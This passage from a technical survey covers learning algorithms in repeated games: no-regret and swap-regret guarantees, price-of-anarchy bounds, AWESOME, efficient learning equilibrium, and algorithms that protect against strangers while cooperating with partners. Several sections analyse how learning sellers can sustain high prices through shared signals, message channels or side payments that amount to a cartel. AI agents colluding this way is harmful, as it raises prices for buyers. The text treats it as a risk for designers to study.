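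In many games, players can't do as badly as in the worst game of the same type. In another of Roughgarden's examples, four players each choose one of six servers, and each player's delay is the number of players on their server. In every Nash equilibrium without randomisation, they all choose different servers, for a total delay of 4. No-regret players can do worse, but their total can't exceed 6 on average. For each player, the other three put an average load of 1/2 on each server, so some fixed server would have given that player an average delay of at most 1.5.

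Correlated play can reach this limit. Suppose the players use either servers 0, 2 and 4 or servers 1, 3 and 5 in each round, with two players sharing one of the three. If all such arrangements are equally common, each player's average delay is 1.5, and always using any one server would give the same average. The players still have swap regret, because the next server in the sequence is always free. But if they mix evenly over all arrangements in which two players share a server and the other two each have their own, the total delay is still 6 and nobody has swap regret. In this game, the stronger guarantee of no swap regret doesn't improve the worst case.

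*Learning in Games* (2016) lists other upper bounds on the price of anarchy: 1.33 for traffic in which each driver is a negligible part of the flow, 1.58 for first-price auctions, and 2 for auctions in which every bidder pays. These are worst-case limits rather than predictions, and *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that a game's true price of anarchy can be lower than its smoothness bound.

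Some games have no useful smoothness bound. Roughgarden gives the example of players who build a network by choosing their own links. If one player switches to its part of the best network while the others keep their old links, the network may split into disconnected parts, which gives every player an unlimited loss.

### Whose payoff counts

The sellers' total payoff leaves out the buyers, so by that measure the 101-round schedule does much better than the competitive price.

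In the standard market with two sellers, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises joint profit from about 0.45 to 0.67 per potential buyer. The buyers' surplus, which is what their purchases are worth to them minus the price, falls from 0.72 to 0.33. This surplus equals ¼ ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − p))) when both sellers charge p. Buyers lose more than sellers gain because some buyers stop buying.

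Even a total that counts everyone's payoffs can stay the same while one group loses. In Nisan and Zerah's market, buyers have to buy and every extra dollar they pay goes to a seller, so the total is the same whether both sellers charge 2 or 1,000. Auction research usually includes the auctioneer's revenue in the total, so if bidders with equal values keep their bids low together, the auctioneer loses but the total doesn't change. A designer who cares about buyers or auctioneers has to measure their payoffs separately.

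### Better guarantees when conditions change

A dynamic benchmark gives each player a stronger guarantee, but in a fixed game it doesn't improve the group's worst case. Crippa and colleagues derive this from their result that the reachable joint distributions are still the whole set of coarse correlated equilibria. In the 2025 version, the conclusion holds for any non-negative welfare measure that depends on the players' actions, such as the payoff of the worst-off player. The buyers' surplus is another such measure, so the worst case for buyers doesn't improve either.

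When the game itself changes, the stronger benchmark can help the group. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* proves that if every game in the sequence is (λ, μ)-smooth, then

total payoff ≥ [λβ/(1 + μ)] × (best possible total) − ng/(1 + μ),

where n is the number of players and g is the most regret that any of them has over the whole game. The new term, β, is the share of the best possible total that a central planner could achieve if each player could change action only as often as the benchmark allows.

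For example, suppose two couriers each choose one of three districts, and split the orders if they choose the same one. In the first half of the day, the orders in districts A, B and C are worth 6, 4 and 0 per round. In the second half, they are worth 0, 4 and 6. The best plan covers A and B in the first half and B and C in the second, for 10 per round. If neither courier can change district, the best plan averages 7, so β is 0.7. If each can change once, β is 1. Games of this kind are (1, 1)-smooth, so the guaranteed total rises from 3.5 to 5 per round, apart from the regret term.

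Allowing more changes than the game requires raises the achievable bound on g without any benefit, because β can't exceed 1. The result concerns only what a designer can guarantee, so ordinary no-regret couriers might still adapt well.

### Safe with strangers, cooperative with partners

A designer may want more than a guaranteed minimum payoff for the group. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to build algorithms that cooperate with compatible partners and protect their user against everyone else.

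No algorithm can play optimally against every possible opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, show this with a prisoner's dilemma and two opponents. One cooperates forever if the player's first move is to cooperate, and otherwise defects forever. The other cooperates forever if the player's first move is to defect, and otherwise defects forever. The player's first move therefore fixes how its opponent will play from then on, but the player has to make that move before it can tell which opponent it faces. Designers therefore have to choose which opponents their algorithm should do best against.

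Conitzer and Sandholm (2007), in *AWESOME*, chose opponents who eventually settle on a fixed mixed strategy. Their algorithm's name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". It works in blocks of rounds:

1. Before the game, compute a Nash equilibrium of the single round, and begin by playing one's own part of it.
2. After each block, compare how often every player took each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If they are close, carry on.
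3. If they aren't, start with a random action, and after each block switch to another if it would have done clearly better. Continue as long as the others' frequencies stay about the same from block to block.
4. If the frequencies shift, forget everything and start again.

The blocks get longer and the tests get stricter, so chance fluctuations eventually stop causing restarts. The algorithm also tests its own actions, because if its random draws happen to look wrong, copies of it will restart, and it has to restart with them.

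Conitzer and Sandholm prove that, for any number of players and actions, the algorithm learns a best reply to opponents whose strategies eventually stop changing, and that copies of it converge to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other. In their experiments, fictitious play found the best reply to a fixed opponent faster than the algorithm did. Fictitious play doesn't converge in every game, but in one where it does, the two methods were about equally fast against copies of themselves.

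The copies must know the game, see each other's actions and compute the same equilibrium in advance. The algorithm also has no guarantee against opponents who never settle, and its equilibrium strategy isn't always safe. In the game of chicken described earlier, a driver who gives way two-thirds of the time averages 1.33 against someone who always drives on, whereas always giving way guarantees 2.

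Combining convergence with a no-regret guarantee was difficult. In *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, Banerjee and Peng describe an earlier algorithm, ReDVaLeR, that could guarantee either bounded regret against arbitrary opponents or convergence when playing copies of itself, but not both. It also had to distinguish copies of itself from other opponents whose strategies changed.

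### Making the choice of algorithm an equilibrium

A player might still gain by secretly replacing a cooperative algorithm with another one. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore require the algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium whatever the game turns out to be. In an efficient learning equilibrium, players who keep to their algorithms earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, and a player who switches gains almost nothing. Both conditions must hold within a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of actions and the required precision.

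In their algorithm for two players, the players first explore the game together. If each has k actions, player 1 repeats each action k times while player 2 keeps cycling through all k, so they try every combination in k² rounds. For two sellers with 15 prices each, that takes 225 rounds. The players then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it, using a shared rule to choose if there are several.

If one player departs from the plan, the other tries to make the deviator's payoff as low as possible. The punishing player may not know all the payoffs yet, so it starts by assuming that every untried combination of actions is ideal for punishment. When a combination turns out to be less effective, the player corrects its estimate and recomputes its strategy. It makes at most k² corrections, one for each combination.

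This retaliation is designed as a threat, unlike the fallback in the 101-round schedule. While punishing, the algorithm ignores its own payoff, so it has no general no-regret guarantee. It also treats any opponent that doesn't follow the exploration plan as a deviator, even a harmless one.

The punisher needs to see the deviator's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that without this information, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. In their example, player 1 sees both players' actions but only its own payoffs, which are the same in two possible games. Each payoff pair lists player 1's payoff first.

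| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays bottom | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right in game 1, and top and left in game 2. But in game 2, player 2 can behave as if the game were game 1. Player 1 can't tell the difference and plays bottom, so player 2 earns 10 instead of 9 and player 1 earns 1 instead of 6. This problem disappears when both players always receive the same payoff as each other. They can then play at random until they have probably tried every combination. After that, each repeats the action it took when the highest payoff first occurred.

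Brafman and Tennenholtz let the players pay each other so that they can reach the highest total payoff, not just that of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the highest total is 10, all of which goes to player 1, while players 1 and 2 could secure 1 and 4 on their own. If player 1 pays 6.5 to player 2, each ends up with 2.5 more than it could secure alone. The published proof sets the payment at only 2.5, which would leave player 2 with less than the 4 it could secure alone, but dividing the gain equally, as in this example, repairs the proof. Competing sellers who used this scheme would be forming a cartel with side payments.

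*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) applies the approach to auctions in which an organiser supplies the bidding algorithms. It also allows the system that monitors the bidders to fail temporarily, as long as the system eventually works reliably.

### A minimum payoff instead of low regret

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, object to the no-regret guarantee because it rules out cooperating with tit-for-tat. They replace it with three requirements, which an algorithm must meet with high probability after a reasonable number of rounds:

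- **Targeted optimality.** Against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as the best reply.
- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- **Safety.** Against anyone else, it earns nearly as much as it could secure against an opponent who only wanted to hurt it.

This kind of safety is weaker than having no regret, but it allows cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, two players who insist only on their secure payoff of 0.2 can cooperate and earn 0.6, which no-regret players can't do for long.

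Powers and Shoham's own algorithm starts with a trial period. It first commits to the mixed strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent learned to reply well. If that doesn't work, it may switch to best replies before the period ends. It then chooses one approach for the rest of the game, playing a best reply if the opponent seems stationary and keeping its committed strategy if that has earned a high payoff. Whenever its average payoff falls too low, it switches for a while to the strategy that guarantees its minimum payoff.

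Powers and Shoham tested their algorithm in a tournament with ten other strategies on a large collection of games, each lasting 200,000 rounds. Over the last 20,000 rounds, it earned the most against every opponent except itself. Against copies of itself, it came a close second to a method called Hyper-Q, which sometimes found outcomes with a high total payoff that their algorithm doesn't consider. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, their algorithm will normally defect, and the compatibility requirement allows this because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The proven guarantee also takes many rounds to apply. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a result within 0.01 of the target with 95% probability requires 20 million rounds times a constant.

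Jacob Crandall and colleagues studied cooperation between programs and people in *Cooperating with machines* (2018). They gave a reinforcement learning algorithm the ability to exchange simple, non-binding messages that had no direct effect on payoffs.

The schedule with a fallback is a more recent answer to the same problem. It protects better against strangers than Powers and Shoham require, but it can't sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because it is a no-regret algorithm.

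### Choosing the guarantee

The table shows which joint distributions each guarantee permits in a long game.

| Guarantee | Joint distributions it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns at least their secure minimum | All those that give each player that minimum | Exploitation below the minimum, but not cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or a steady monopoly price |
| Everyone has no external regret | All coarse correlated equilibria | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and a steady monopoly price, but not the 101-round schedule |
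| Everyone has no regret against a dynamic benchmark with few changes | The same set, if the game is fixed | Also very slow schedules, and slow adjustment when a player's dominant action changes |
| Everyone uses projected gradient ascent | Only semicoarse correlated equilibria | Also the 101-round schedule, if the price list includes suitable alternatives |
| Everyone has no swap regret | All correlated equilibria | Also prices well above the competitive one in the standard market, but not taking turns in chicken |
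| Everyone is domination-avoiding | Only mixtures of actions that survive repeated elimination | Prices well above the competitive one in the standard market |
| Copies converge to a Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibria, among copies only | Lasting correlation between copies |
| One player has no external regret and the other is an optimiser | Any in which the first player has no external regret | Large losses relative to a fixed action, but not manipulation |
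| One player has no swap regret and the other is an optimiser | Mixtures of cases in which the optimiser commits and the learner makes a best reply | Payoffs for the optimiser above the Stackelberg value, but not high prices |

If coordination would harm outsiders, low swap regret for every learner is the safest of these guarantees in the markets studied so far. However, it takes many more rounds to become useful than a guarantee of low external regret.

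Low swap regret can also help the group. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) describes games that are only "conditionally" smooth. In these games, players with no internal regret achieve at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best total, but coarse correlated equilibria can be much worse. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where the group does best if everyone forgoes an immediate gain, the designer needs a weaker guarantee. With that guarantee, the user may keep missing easy improvements against strangers.

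Designers can create a guarantee instead of choosing one from a fixed list. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest starting with the no-swap-regret menu and adding outcomes that may help the learner.

### Choosing the algorithm, the information and the horizon

Two algorithms with the same guarantee can have very different effects, as multiplicative weights and the algorithm built for the 101-round schedule do. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that, for the learning dynamics it studies, either play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium or the average total payoff is better than the smoothness bound. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the Nash equilibrium may be as poor as the one in the delivery example. A designer therefore has to test the algorithm in games like the one it will be used in, and with the other algorithms likely to be playing.

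Coordination also depends on what the agents can observe. In *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015) give all the agents the same random signal. Their learning algorithm then reaches, with high probability, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Agents that follow a fixed cycle can also play each combination of actions as often as the equilibrium requires over the long run, but Borowski and colleagues point out that these agents are not playing the correlated equilibrium at any given moment.

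In the four-round cycle for chicken, for example, both drivers give way in the first two rounds. A driver who knew the schedule could gain 1 in each of those rounds by driving on. A mediator can prevent this by drawing the outcome at random and telling each driver only their own part. With a public signal, a driver who worked out how the other interprets it could still take advantage of them. Sellers can also use a shared signal to keep prices high. They can do the same with a message channel, as in Anthropic's Bertrand market.

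Shared code makes coordination much easier. AWESOME needs every copy to compute the same equilibrium, and efficient learning equilibrium needs a common order of exploration and a common rule for choosing among equilibria. The 101-round schedule needs a common clock. An organiser who supplies all the software, for example for a fleet of delivery vehicles, can build in these shared features. The resulting system can be fragile, because an agent that restarts or miscounts can look like a deviator. Identical programs can also coordinate where nobody wants them to, as the UCB sellers did.

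Patient players can sustain cooperation that a no-regret guarantee rules out. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 10. If one defection ends cooperation permanently, the defector gains 8 once and loses 7 in every later round. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the player gives each round at least 8/15 (about 53%) of the weight of the round before. Conitzer and Sandholm note that if players care only about the current round, every equilibrium of the repeated game is an equilibrium of the single round, so cooperation fails. Making agents more patient can therefore help a group that shares a road or a server, but it can also make price cuts unattractive to competing sellers, as it did for the Q-learners.
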